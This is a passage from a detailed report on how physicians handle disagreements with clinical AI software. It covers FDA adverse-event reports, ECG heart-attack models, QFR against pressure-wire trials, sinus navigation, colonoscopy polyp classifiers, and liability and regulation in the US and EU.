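| Algorithm error | 25 (9%) | Software wrongly indicated normal blood flow in a heart artery |
| Use of the device | 18 (7%) | A user moved a radiotherapy target by accident |
| Other device faults | 5 (2%) | Software froze while displaying images |

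These shares are a poor guide to AI software in general, because 184 of the 266 reports concerned a single mammography machine, and most of those were about mechanical faults, such as parts that broke or moved unexpectedly. Without that machine's reports, algorithm errors would account for up to 30% of the total.

Patients suffered harm in 43 of the reported events. In 23 of them, the harm was extra X-ray exposure, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. Two reports described deaths. In one, an ultrasound scan had failed to show a leaking heart valve after the user chose their own settings instead of the manufacturer's. In the other, an anonymous reporter blamed insulin-dosing software for a death, which the manufacturer could not confirm.

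Use problems led to harm in 10 of 18 reports (56%), compared with 33 of 248 reports of device problems (13%). This doesn't prove that user mistakes are four times as dangerous, because people may report a broken scanner even if nobody was hurt but report a user's mistake mainly when it injures someone. Manufacturers also wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and they have an interest in blaming the user.

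In five reports, people used a home heart monitor during a heart attack and received a reading of normal rhythm. At least one delayed seeking help as a result. The monitor could detect certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so the manufacturer called these use errors. A stroke team would make the same kind of mistake if it took the absence of an alert as proof that the basilar artery was open, when its software never checked that artery.

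The search included known LVO products but found no reports about them, which is weak evidence that they are safe. The search ended six months before the FDA's letter to stroke teams, and a needless angiogram that causes no injury may never be reported. Hospitals submitted only 11 of the reports, and 14 were voluntary. Voluntary reports depend on someone recognizing that the software contributed to an event and taking the time to report it.

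The database also doesn't record how often people use each device. Ten reports could come from a thousand uses or from ten million, so nobody can use them to calculate an error rate or fairly compare two products. Investigators usually can't verify a report or determine what caused the event from the text alone. Reports about navigation software in sinus surgery, which the next section discusses, have the same limits.

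### Is over-trust or dismissal the greater risk?

The evidence for over-trust is stronger. Researchers have had physicians read the same images with and without a false AI finding, and the false finding changed what less experienced physicians reported. Over-trust may also grow with familiarity, which is one possible explanation for the falling rejection rate that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found.

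The evidence that false alarms make stroke teams ignore real ones is indirect. Two hospitals abandoned their software, but neither study tracked whether physicians responded differently to correct alerts after a run of false ones. In the endoscopy study, physicians dismissed correct advice, but the study did not show that earlier errors by the AI were the reason.

The consequences of a mistake depend on when it happens. Before the arterial puncture, ignoring a correct alert mostly loses the time the alert would have saved, provided that someone still reads the CTA promptly. Believing a false alert can send a patient to the angiography suite unnecessarily, particularly at night if only a resident has read the scan.

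Once the patient is in the suite, the operator can use a device needlessly by trusting the AI too much, or leave a clot untreated by dismissing its alert. The extra views in the sample stop rule help guard against both mistakes, and no one has to decide how much to trust the software.

A hospital could check its own records for alarm fatigue. For each alert that proved correct, it would measure how long the first physician took to open the full scan, then compare the delays after several false alarms with the delays after correct alerts. If physicians take longer after false alarms, raising the alert threshold might help, but the hospital would have to weigh that against the additional clots the software would miss.

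## How do other procedures handle a disagreement with AI?

Physicians in other specialties also face conflicts between software and their own findings, but most can resolve them more easily than a stroke team can. They may have a simple second test, a default action that does little harm if it is wrong, or more time to check.

| Procedure | AI or software output | Deciding evidence | Default in a disagreement |
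|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | A heart tracing suggests a blocked coronary artery | Coronary angiogram, together with a blood test | Take the angiogram, but treat only a blockage or narrowing that someone can see |
| Coronary narrowing | A narrowing limits blood flow | Pressure wire | Follow the wire |
| Sinus surgery | The instrument's tip is at a certain point | Landmarks that the surgeon can see and touch | Stop advancing and recheck |
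| Colonoscopy | A polyp is harmless or precancerous | A pathologist's examination | Remove the polyp and send it to pathology |

### Heart attack: an alert from the electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. If one part of the tracing, the ST segment, rises by a set number of millimeters, the patient may have a blocked coronary artery. A physician or ambulance crew then summons the catheter team, a step hospitals call activation. The operator takes a coronary angiogram and, if an artery is blocked, usually opens it with a stent.

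The millimeter criteria miss many blockages and cause many false activations, so companies have trained AI to read the ECG. Two recent US studies tested Queen of Hearts, a model from the Slovak company Powerful Medical. In both, researchers applied the model to stored ECGs after physicians or ambulance crews had summoned the team. The results therefore show what the AI might have changed if hospitals had relied on it. Powerful Medical ran the analysis for one study and employs an author of the other.

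Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, examined 304 activations at a Houston hospital. In 118 of them (39%), the patient had no acute coronary blockage. The AI gave a negative result for 86 of these patients, but also for 20 of the 186 who did have a blockage. If the hospital had canceled all 106 activations with a negative AI result, 19% of those patients would have been having a heart attack that needed urgent treatment.

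The second study, *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Sharkey, Herman and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,523 activations at three experienced centers. It grouped the patients by whether the angiogram showed a culprit (the narrowing or clot that caused the attack) and whether their blood had raised levels of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases.

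| Final diagnosis | Patients | Positive AI result | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised troponin, culprit found | 2,076 | 94% | 6.3% |
| Raised troponin, no culprit | 314 | 61% | 10% |
| Normal troponin, no culprit | 133 | 20% | 3.9% |

Here the AI was negative for 355 patients, and 128 of them (36%) had a culprit. A negative result was less reassuring than in Houston mainly because a larger share of these patients had a real blockage. The published PPV of 98.6% leaves out the patients in the middle row. Counting their 193 positive results as wrong lowers it to about 90%.

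### What an open coronary artery can mean

As in stroke, an open artery does not prove that the alert was false. In Sharkey and colleagues' study, 18% of patients with a culprit already had normal flow when the operator took the first pictures. The operator can often still see the damaged spot in the artery wall. Cooper and colleagues counted such a patient as a true case if troponin had also risen very high. Stroke teams have no equivalent blood test in routine use, so they rely on the earlier CTA to show that a clot was there.

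Troponin can also rise without a culprit. In takotsubo syndrome, part of the heart muscle suddenly weakens, often after severe stress, and the ECG can look like that of a heart attack. The AI was positive for 78% of these patients and for 67% of those with inflammation of the heart muscle and its lining. In these cases it had detected heart disease that a stent could not treat. Sharkey and colleagues note that earlier research found no ECG feature that reliably separates such conditions from a blocked artery. The higher death rate in this group could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to send a patient home just because the angiogram was clear.

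Hospitals disagree about whether to call such cases false activations. *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform on False Cardiac Catheterization Laboratory* did not count takotsubo as one, because nobody could have told it apart from a heart attack before the angiogram, and the hospital's false activation rate was about 10%. Cooper and colleagues counted any activation without an acute culprit as false and found a rate of 39%, although their hospital also treated unusually complex patients. In Houston, a quarter of the patients with a false activation still had coronary disease that needed treatment and went on to have a stent, balloon treatment or bypass surgery.

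### Who may cancel the catheter team

In Houston, an emergency physician can summon the team without a cardiologist's approval, but the cardiologist can cancel. Cardiologists did so in only 5 of the 304 cases. Troponin tests later ruled out a heart attack in four of those patients, but a delayed angiogram showed that the fifth had one. Cooper and colleagues cite cancellation rates of up to 60% elsewhere. They also cite evidence that letting cardiologists decide on every activation affects the time to treatment, so reducing false activations this way may delay care.

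A specialist can add a check by reading the ECG remotely before the patient arrives. *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports that systems with remote consultation had a higher positive predictive value than those in which ambulance crews interpreted the ECG alone.

AI could serve as another check. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review, describes a US registry of 1,032 patients in which AI would have cut false activations from 41.8% to 7.9%. According to the review, the study can't establish the effect of using the software live because it applied the software after the fact.

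The AI's errors also depend on the confidence threshold. *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* reports on 88 ECGs that met the traditional criteria, 20 of them from patients without an acute blockage. When only high-confidence positive results counted, the AI wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 and missed 2 of the 68 real blockages. When medium-confidence positive results also counted, it missed none but wrongly flagged 4. These numbers are too small to choose a threshold from.

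Cooper and colleagues conclude that the AI should not be used as a stand-alone test, and their figures support this. A 19% chance of a blocked artery despite a negative AI result is far too high to justify canceling the activation. A negative result could more safely prompt a repeat ECG, a quick ultrasound of the heart or a call to the cardiologist while the team continues to prepare. It should count least after a cardiac arrest, where the AI recognized only 9 of 16 false activations. The AI did much better with thickened heart muscle, the most common cause of false activations, recognizing 15 of 17.

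### Coronary narrowing: software against a pressure wire

Many patients have a coronary artery that is narrowed but not blocked. If the narrowing is intermediate, the operator can't reliably tell from the angiogram whether it reduces blood flow enough to justify a stent.

The established test is fractional flow reserve (FFR). The operator passes a thin pressure-sensing wire beyond the narrowing and gives a drug, usually adenosine, to increase blood flow. FFR is the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it, so a pressure of 100 before and 75 beyond gives an FFR of 0.75. At 0.80 or below, the narrowing counts as significant and the operator will usually treat it.

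Quantitative flow ratio (QFR) estimates the FFR without the wire or the drug. *The Contemporary Role of Intracoronary Physiological Assessment* explains that the software builds a three-dimensional model of the artery from the angiogram, then estimates how fast blood flows by counting the video frames it takes the contrast to move along the artery. The cutoff is again 0.80. QFR relies on a simplified model of blood flow, whereas a competing product, FFRangio, combines software with AI, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Novel Method to Assess Coronary Flow Similar to Gold Standard* (2026). With either product, the operator can compare the estimate with a direct measurement in the same artery a few minutes later.

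QFR and FFR usually agree. *Angiography-Based Fractional Flow Reserve* reports that QFR put the narrowing on the same side of the cutoff as FFR in 87% of cases in a European and Japanese study and 93% in a Chinese one. In *Real-World Comparison of FFR and QFR*, they disagreed in 11% of cases. QFR underestimated the severity in 63% of those disagreements, so relying on it would have left a significant narrowing untreated. In the other 37%, the patient could have received an unnecessary stent.

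### What happened when operators relied on the software

The FAVOR III Europe trial tested whether an 11% disagreement rate is tolerable, as it might be if most of the disagreements are close calls. Researchers at 34 centers randomly assigned 2,000 patients to treatment guided by QFR or by FFR, with 0.80 as the cutoff for both. The American College of Cardiology's *FAVOR III Europe* (2024) reports that 6.7% of the QFR group died, had a heart attack or needed an unplanned procedure on a coronary artery within a year, compared with 4.2% of the FFR group.

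The trial tested whether QFR was no more than 3.4 percentage points worse. The difference was 2.5 points, but its confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.2, so the trial could not rule out a difference larger than 3.4. The average procedure took 46 minutes in both groups, so QFR didn't save time either.

Operators in the QFR group implanted 823 stents in the narrowings under study, compared with 650 in the FFR group. The gap was widest in the circumflex artery and its branches, where 37% of narrowings were significant by QFR but 15% by FFR.

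More stents could lead to more heart attacks, but complications during the first procedure explain little of the difference between the groups. The percentages work out to about 37 heart attacks in the QFR group and 20 in the FFR group. According to *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve for coronary revascularization* (2024), the trial's main report, 10 patients in the QFR group and 7 in the FFR group had a heart attack related to the procedure. That accounts for about 3 of the 17 extra heart attacks. The rest may have come from later problems with stents, from narrowings that the software wrongly classified as not needing treatment, or partly from chance.

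The gap did not widen after the first year. *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve* (Andersen, Holm and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.2% of patients in each group had an event between the first and second years. Over the two years, the rates were 9.7% and 7.4%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Two trials published in 2026 had better results with other products. *ALL-RISE* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) describes a trial of FFRangio in 1,930 patients, and *Angiography-Based FFR Approach Matches Gold Standard Results Without Wires* (HospiMedica) gives the event rates for each group. *Angiography-based FFR validated in patients with coronary artery disease* (AuntMinnie) covers FAST III, which tested a measure called vessel FFR in 2,211 patients.

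| Trial | Product | Events within a year, software vs. wire | Treatment given, software vs. wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVOR III Europe | QFR | 6.7% vs. 4.2% | 54% vs. 46% of patients |
| ALL-RISE | FFRangio | 6.9% vs. 7.1% | 44% vs. 35% of narrowings |
| FAST III | Vessel FFR | 7.5% vs. 7.5% | 45% vs. 36% of patients |

*From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* suggests that differences between the manufacturers' algorithms may partly explain the conflicting results. But in all three trials, operators who relied on software treated more narrowings. In ALL-RISE, they treated about nine more of every 100 narrowings, and their patients had no fewer deaths, heart attacks or repeat procedures after a year. The patients did no worse, but some probably received a stent they didn't need.

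None of these trials tested how to resolve a disagreement. Operators in the software group normally had no wire measurement to compare with the software's estimate, so the trials compared only the outcomes of using one method or the other.

### When to use the wire

The main report of FAVOR III Europe advises against using QFR if FFR is available, and the American College of Cardiology drew the same conclusion for intermediate narrowings. The 2024 European guidelines had given QFR their strongest class of recommendation. *Guideline recommendations for QFR should be revisited* sets out the dispute over whether to withdraw that recommendation. Where no pressure wire is available, QFR still seems better than the operator's eye alone. In an earlier Chinese trial of 3,825 patients, 5.8% of those treated using QFR had an event within a year, compared with 8.8% of those whose operators used only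 the angiogram.

A compromise is to use the wire only when the estimate is close to the cutoff. *Diagnostic performance and clinical implications for enhancing a hybrid quantitative flow ratio–FFR* modeled a rule with three zones:

- QFR below 0.77: treat the narrowing.
- QFR from 0.77 to 0.87: measure FFR with the wire.
- QFR above 0.87: leave the narrowing alone.

In that study, the rule would have avoided 57% of wire measurements. It is a research proposal, not a guideline, but its performance can be roughly estimated from the validation studies, where the differences between QFR and FFR had a standard deviation of 0.06. If those differences follow a bell curve centered on zero, a patient with a QFR of 0.82 has about a 37% chance of an FFR at or below 0.80. At the upper edge of the middle zone, a QFR of 0.87, the chance falls to about 12%. At the lower edge, a QFR of 0.77, there is about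 a 31% chance that the FFR is above 0.80 and the narrowing doesn't need treatment. The risk of needless treatment at the lower edge is therefore higher than the risk of missed disease at the upper edge. The calculation ignores how common each FFR value is, so it shows only why a middle zone makes sense.

Poor images are another reason to use the wire. The software needs at least two views, ideally 25 degrees or more apart, with enough contrast and no overlapping vessels. Without them, a QFR of 0.90 may be no more trustworthy than one of 0.82. The circumflex results in FAVOR III Europe suggest extra caution in that artery too, although no trial has tested a separate rule for it.

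### Sinus surgery: when the screen shows the wrong place

In sinus surgery, navigation software guides an instrument that is already inside the patient. The sinuses lie next to the eyes, brain and carotid arteries, so an error of a few millimeters can be serious. The patient has a CT scan before the operation. Staff match the scan to the patient's head, a step called registration, and the system then shows the instrument's tip as a moving mark on the scan.

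In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to its TruDi Navigation System. Reuters investigated the product in February 2026, and Tuoi Tre News published the full report as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the roughly three years before AI was added, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterward, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

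Those later reports described injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly involved the system misleading surgeons about where their instruments were. Fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two others allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

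Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, denies that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries. It told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, from fewer than 3 to about 25. The number of uses is unknown, as with other device reports to the FDA, so the rise doesn't show that the risk per operation changed. Hospitals may have bought more systems, or staff may have become more willing to report problems. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

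It is also unclear whether AI contributed to the wrong positions. Acclarent says the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plots the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Poor registration or a tracker that slipped during the operation could also put the mark on the screen in the wrong place, and either can happen without AI. To find the cause, an investigator would need the system's logs and a record of any accuracy checks, which a short report to the FDA is unlikely to contain.

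### Checking the position and giving up on navigation

The steps below are inferred from how navigation works, not taken from a published stop rule.

The surgeon can test the system by touching the tip of an instrument to a landmark that is plainly visible through the endoscope, the thin camera in the nose. Good landmarks are bone or firmly attached to bone, such as the front of the middle turbinate (a curl of bone on the side wall of the nose) or the back edge of the septum. If the tip is touching the landmark but the screen shows the tip somewhere else, the screen is wrong. A landmark near the planned work is better than one near the nostril, because a match at the front of the face does not guarantee accuracy deep in the head.

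The surgeon should check the navigation right after registration, again before working near the eye, the skull base or a carotid artery, and whenever someone may have bumped the tracker. The CT dates from before the operation, so it will still show tissue that the surgeon has since removed. That mismatch is expected, but solid bone should still match.

When a check fails, the surgeon should stop advancing the instrument. The team can inspect the tracker, repeat the registration and test two landmarks. If the error persists or comes back, the surgeon should stop relying on navigation for the rest of the operation. The surgeon can continue where the endoscope shows the anatomy clearly, but should otherwise end the procedure, because surgery for chronic sinusitis can nearly always be postponed.

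A balloon procedure is harder to check because the tip of the wire passes out of the endoscope's view. In one of the lawsuits, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery." A court order prevented Reuters from reviewing those records. If the lawyer's account is accurate, the surgeon saw no conflict between the screen and the anatomy that could have made him stop. For some sinuses, the surgeon can check the wire's position with an X-ray or a lighted tip that makes the skin above it glow, but otherwise has to rely on the screen alone.

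### Colonoscopy: is the polyp worth removing?

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for polyps, small growths on the bowel wall. One type, the adenoma, can slowly turn into cancer, while a small hyperplastic polyp is usually harmless. A third type, the sessile serrated lesion, can also become cancerous but is easy to mistake for a hyperplastic polyp. Endoscopists usually remove nearly all polyps and send them to a pathologist, whose diagnosis arrives after the examination.

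Removing every polyp and sending it to pathology is a lot of work for little benefit when the polyp is 5 mm or smaller. *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps* cites a risk of invasive cancer as low as 0.009% in polyps this small. Software that classifies a polyp on the screen could let the endoscopist leave a harmless one in place, or remove an adenoma and discard it without paying for pathology.

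For leaving small polyps in the lower bowel, the European endoscopy society requires 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity for adenomas. The American society requires that at least 90% of the polyps judged harmless are harmless. For removing and discarding polyps, the European society requires 80% for both sensitivity and specificity.

*Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2026) tested the third generation of Medtronic's GI Genius at four Danish centers. Among 184 small polyps in the lower bowel, the software's sensitivity for adenomas was 93%, but its specificity was only 33%. Of the 31 polyps it labeled as non-adenomas, 8 (26%) were adenomas, and an endoscopist who followed the software would have left them in place. An earlier study of GI Genius had reported a specificity of 93% and found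 that the software was correct nearly 98% of the time when it classified a polyp as harmless.

Pathology can also be wrong. Lagström and colleagues note that pathologists sometimes see only normal tissue in a tiny polyp because it broke up during removal or they cut the sample in the wrong place. Lagström's team doubts that this explains all of the software's apparent errors.

### Rules for disagreement and low confidence

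GI Genius sometimes gives "no prediction" instead of classifying a polyp. In Denmark, this happened with 33 of the 221 small polyps in the lower bowel (15%). In a separate analysis, Lagström and colleagues assumed that endoscopists would remove any polyp the software couldn't classify. *Advancements in real-time oncology diagnosis* describes a multicenter study of another program with a similar "uncertain" category, in which each assessment took about 40 seconds. The endoscopists removed every polyp they had imaged, so an uncertain result put no patient at risk.

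Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln, a group in Montreal, proposed in *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (2025) that a polyp should skip pathology only if the endoscopist and the AI agree on the diagnosis. Endoscopists and the AI agreed on 326 of 439 small polyps (74%), and the shared diagnosis was correct 82.8% of the time. Endoscopists working without AI were correct for 76.7% of 378 other polyps.

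Some of that improvement probably comes from leaving out difficult cases, because the rule sends 113 polyps to pathology while the comparison group includes every polyp. The endoscopists had also seen the AI output before giving their own diagnosis, so their agreement with it was not independent. About 56 of the 326 diagnoses on which they and the AI agreed were still wrong.

*Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* (Dubois, Jalal and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Montreal, examined 754 polyps smaller than 10 mm. When endoscopists accepted the AI's classification of a polyp as neoplastic, meaning precancerous, it was correct 89% of the time. When they accepted a hyperplastic classification, it was correct only 69% of the time. An agreement rule is therefore least reliable for the polyps that an endoscopist might leave in place. A more cautious rule would send all of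 those polyps to pathology, and skip pathology only when the endoscopist and the AI agree that a polyp already removed is an adenoma. An error would then mainly affect the timing of the next colonoscopy.

Overruling the software can also help. Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, studied 1,827 small polyps in routine practice. The AI output alone identified 76% of adenomas. Endoscopists who saw that output corrected many of its misses and identified 86%, about the same as the 84% identified by those who worked without it. The study was not randomized, and endoscopists partly chose when to use the AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review, also finds no significant improvement in studies of live examinations.

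A hospital that stops sending polyps to pathology loses its usual way of finding mistakes. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors for evaluation of computer-aided optical polyp* recommends that two experts review the images without knowing each other's answers, with a third to settle disagreements. The experts in that study agreed only moderately overall, but much more often when highly confident.

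Few hospitals have started discarding polyps, even with these safeguards. *Resect and Retrieve Colorectal Polyps* attributes this mostly to fear that a patient who later develops cancer will blame a discarded polyp.

### A cheap test, a safe default and time to check

The pressure wire is the most useful second test of the four, because it directly measures what the software estimates and gives a result before the operator implants anything. In ALL-RISE, procedures with a wire took a median of three minutes longer. The sinus surgeon's test takes seconds, but the surgeon has to do it before the instrument reaches a dangerous area. A pathologist's result takes much longer, but the delay hardly matters for a small polyp that the endoscopist has already removed.

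The defaults also differ in how easily a physician can correct them. An operator who leaves a coronary narrowing alone can usually place a stent later, but can't simply remove one. Ending a sinus operation early means another appointment. Removing a harmless polyp is irreversible, but it does the patient little harm beyond a small risk of bleeding. In each case, the physician can choose the safer action and use the second test to decide.

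Heart attack treatment is the closest comparison to stroke because the team can't pause in this way. Heart muscle dies while they wait, so hospitals accept many false activations and use the angiogram to confirm or rule out a blockage. Once the angiogram is clear, though, the heart team can stop as safely as the stroke team can.

Stroke software could adopt the "no prediction" result from colonoscopy and the middle zone from coronary testing. If a program gives each CTA a score, as JLK's does, a hospital could have a physician read scans with middling scores first. But narrowed arteries can score well above the alert threshold, so a physician would still have to read high-scoring scans before the puncture.

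## What do regulators and courts expect of a physician who overrides or follows the AI?

Regulators leave the decision to the physician, whether or not the software sends an alert. If the patient is harmed and sues, the court asks whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision with the same information. The court can find a physician negligent whether they followed the AI or overrode it.

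### An alert is not a diagnosis

Every medical device has an intended use, the purpose for which the manufacturer may sell it. The FDA reminded hospitals in its 2022 letter that triage software for LVO is meant only to change the order in which physicians read scans.

An operator who acts on the alert alone is therefore using the product for a purpose its manufacturer never claimed. US physicians may use a device outside its intended use, and the FDA regulates devices, not physicians' decisions. In a lawsuit, though, the patient's lawyer could show jurors the product label and the FDA's letter, and the manufacturer could use the same documents to blame the hospital. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 review of the law in the UK and Ireland, observed that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

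*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* points out that responsibility is harder to assign when several people share the work. On a stroke team, the operator may assume that the neurologist has read the full CTA, while the neurologist assumes that the radiologist has. A hospital could avoid this by having one named person confirm the reading before the puncture.

### US policy on decision-support software

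In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 29 to replace a version only three weeks old. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals such as an ECG.
- It works with medical information, such as reports, test results and guidelines.
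- It supports a health professional's decision and does not direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

LVO software fails the first criterion because it analyzes a CT scan, so it remains a regulated device. It would also fail the fourth, because the FDA does not accept software for critical, time-sensitive decisions when the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. A hospital-built program that used only the radiologist's report and the text of the alert to advise the stroke team whether to operate would fail the fourth criterion for the same reason.

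The 2026 revision loosened the policy elsewhere. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, the FDA will no longer insist that exempt software offer more than one recommendation. Cooley also criticizes the agency for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics article from 2004. Better evidence for that concern includes Kim and colleagues' aneurysm experiment, in which residents accepted false findings they had rejected when reading alone.

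The FDA's view that people in a hurry can't check a recommendation would be a weak defense for an operator who followed a false alert. The agency was deciding which software to regulate, not excusing physicians from looking at the patient's images. Someone can also read the CTA while staff prepare the suite.

### Monitoring the software after a hospital installs it

The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through a review in which the manufacturer showed that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The agency has considered waiving that review for several types of radiology AI, which would make monitoring after sale more important.

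Manufacturers already have to report certain adverse events, but the FDA is still working out how they should track accuracy in routine use. In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the agency said manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it then asked which monitoring methods are workable, what should trigger a closer assessment, and how users' behavior affects performance. Comments closed in December 2025, and the agency stressed that the request was not guidance. Congress has since ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers for this work. In August 2026, the agency also asked about monitoring in a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026).

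Software can change while a hospital is using it. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make certain planned updates without a new submission to the FDA. If a case goes to court two years after the procedure, the current program may no longer give the result the operator saw, so the version number in the procedure note could matter.

### The right to override under EU law

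Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider can build some safeguards into the system and specify others for the deployer, here the hospital, to put in place. An AI medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is usual for software that informs diagnosis.

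The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system safely. Being able to interrupt the system matters more for software that guides an instrument than for a stroke alert, which a physician can decline to follow.

Article 14 does not specify when a physician should override the AI, and it does not protect one who overrides it carelessly. It also does not require a second physician to agree, because its rule that two people must verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd.

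The EU postponed these duties in its 2026 Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date should apply to medical devices, because it covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### Guidance from accreditors and medical boards

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to train staff, monitor AI tools in use and report safety events confidentially. These recommendations support keeping a log of disagreements between the AI and the physician, but they cover hospital policy and don't address what an operator should do during a procedure.

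In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, advised physicians to be ready to explain why they followed an AI recommendation and to document their reasons if they departed from one. A sentence in the procedure note would normally be enough to document an operator's reasons.

### What negligence means

In a negligence case, the patient generally has to prove that the physician owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Duty is rarely in dispute once the physician has accepted the patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares how the US and Germany decide whether there was a breach. In the US, lay jurors usually weigh testimony from experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on independent,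 court-appointed experts.

Courts use the standard of care to decide whether a physician breached their duty. They traditionally asked what other physicians customarily did, but many now ask what a competent physician would do in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. Under either test, a bad outcome or an AI output that later turns out to be right does not prove negligence by itself.

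Suppose two angiogram views show an artery open, but the operator treats it because of an AI alert, passing a stent retriever through it and tearing the wall. An expert would struggle to describe this as reasonable care, because the angiogram is newer and clearer than the scan that triggered the alert, and the software is labeled as not for diagnostic use. Causation is also easy to prove, because the device made the tear. The operator would have a better defense if the images were ambiguous and a colleague had agreed that a clot was visible.

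The case is less clear if the only mistake was starting an angiogram before anyone had read the CTA. The patient would have to show that a proper reading would have stopped the procedure. If a severe narrowing looked like a blockage even to a careful neuroradiologist, the patient would probably have had the angiogram anyway.

**An operator stops the procedure despite a correct alert.** If the clot dissolved after the CTA, the alert and the decision to stop were both correct. The operator risks liability if a clot was still there, perhaps in a branch that the first view didn't show. The court would then ask whether a careful operator would have taken another view or injected another artery. Recorded views and a second reading of the CTA would be good evidence of care, even if both physicians missed the clot.

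Causation may be harder to prove here. In many US states, the patient must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Pooled trials cited by Lewis and colleagues suggest that thrombectomy leaves about 38% of patients less disabled, which falls short of that standard. Some states also let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery, and an individual patient's chances may have been better than average. Even so, causation will usually be easier to prove when a device tore the patient's artery than when the operator left a clot in place.

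Few real cases are available to test this analysis. Tacconelli and colleagues used a hypothetical case because there were too few medical AI negligence cases to study. The lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system concern software that allegedly misled surgeons about the position of their instruments, so they may be of little use for predicting how a court would judge an operator who saw a conflict and had to choose between the AI and their own findings.

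### What mock jurors thought of radiologists who disagreed with AI

Researchers led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest. The team randomly assigned participants to one of five versions (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Brown University, 2025). One did not mention AI. The others differed in whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rate.

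*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the team's second experiment on the brain-bleed case, with 282 people. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI output. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI output and then with it, and missed the bleeding both times.

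| What participants read about the missed bleed | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| First experiment: no AI | Over 56% |
| First experiment: AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| First experiment: AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| First experiment: AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| Second experiment: AI found it, one reading | 74.7% (106 of 142) |
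| Second experiment: AI found it, two readings | 52.9% (74 of 140) |

Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI. Most of that effect disappeared when the radiologist first read the scan without the AI, even though the mistake and the patient's injury were the same. The difference between reading the scan once and reading it twice was 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The experiment can't show whether participants valued the independent first reading or the extra effort.

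Telling participants the error rate changed their verdicts, but the drop from 50% to a third was for a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Bernstein says people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI once they know that it makes mistakes. For an operator who rejects an alert, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that are false, which was about 65% at the Cornwall hospital. A juror who knew this would have less reason to see the rejection as careless.

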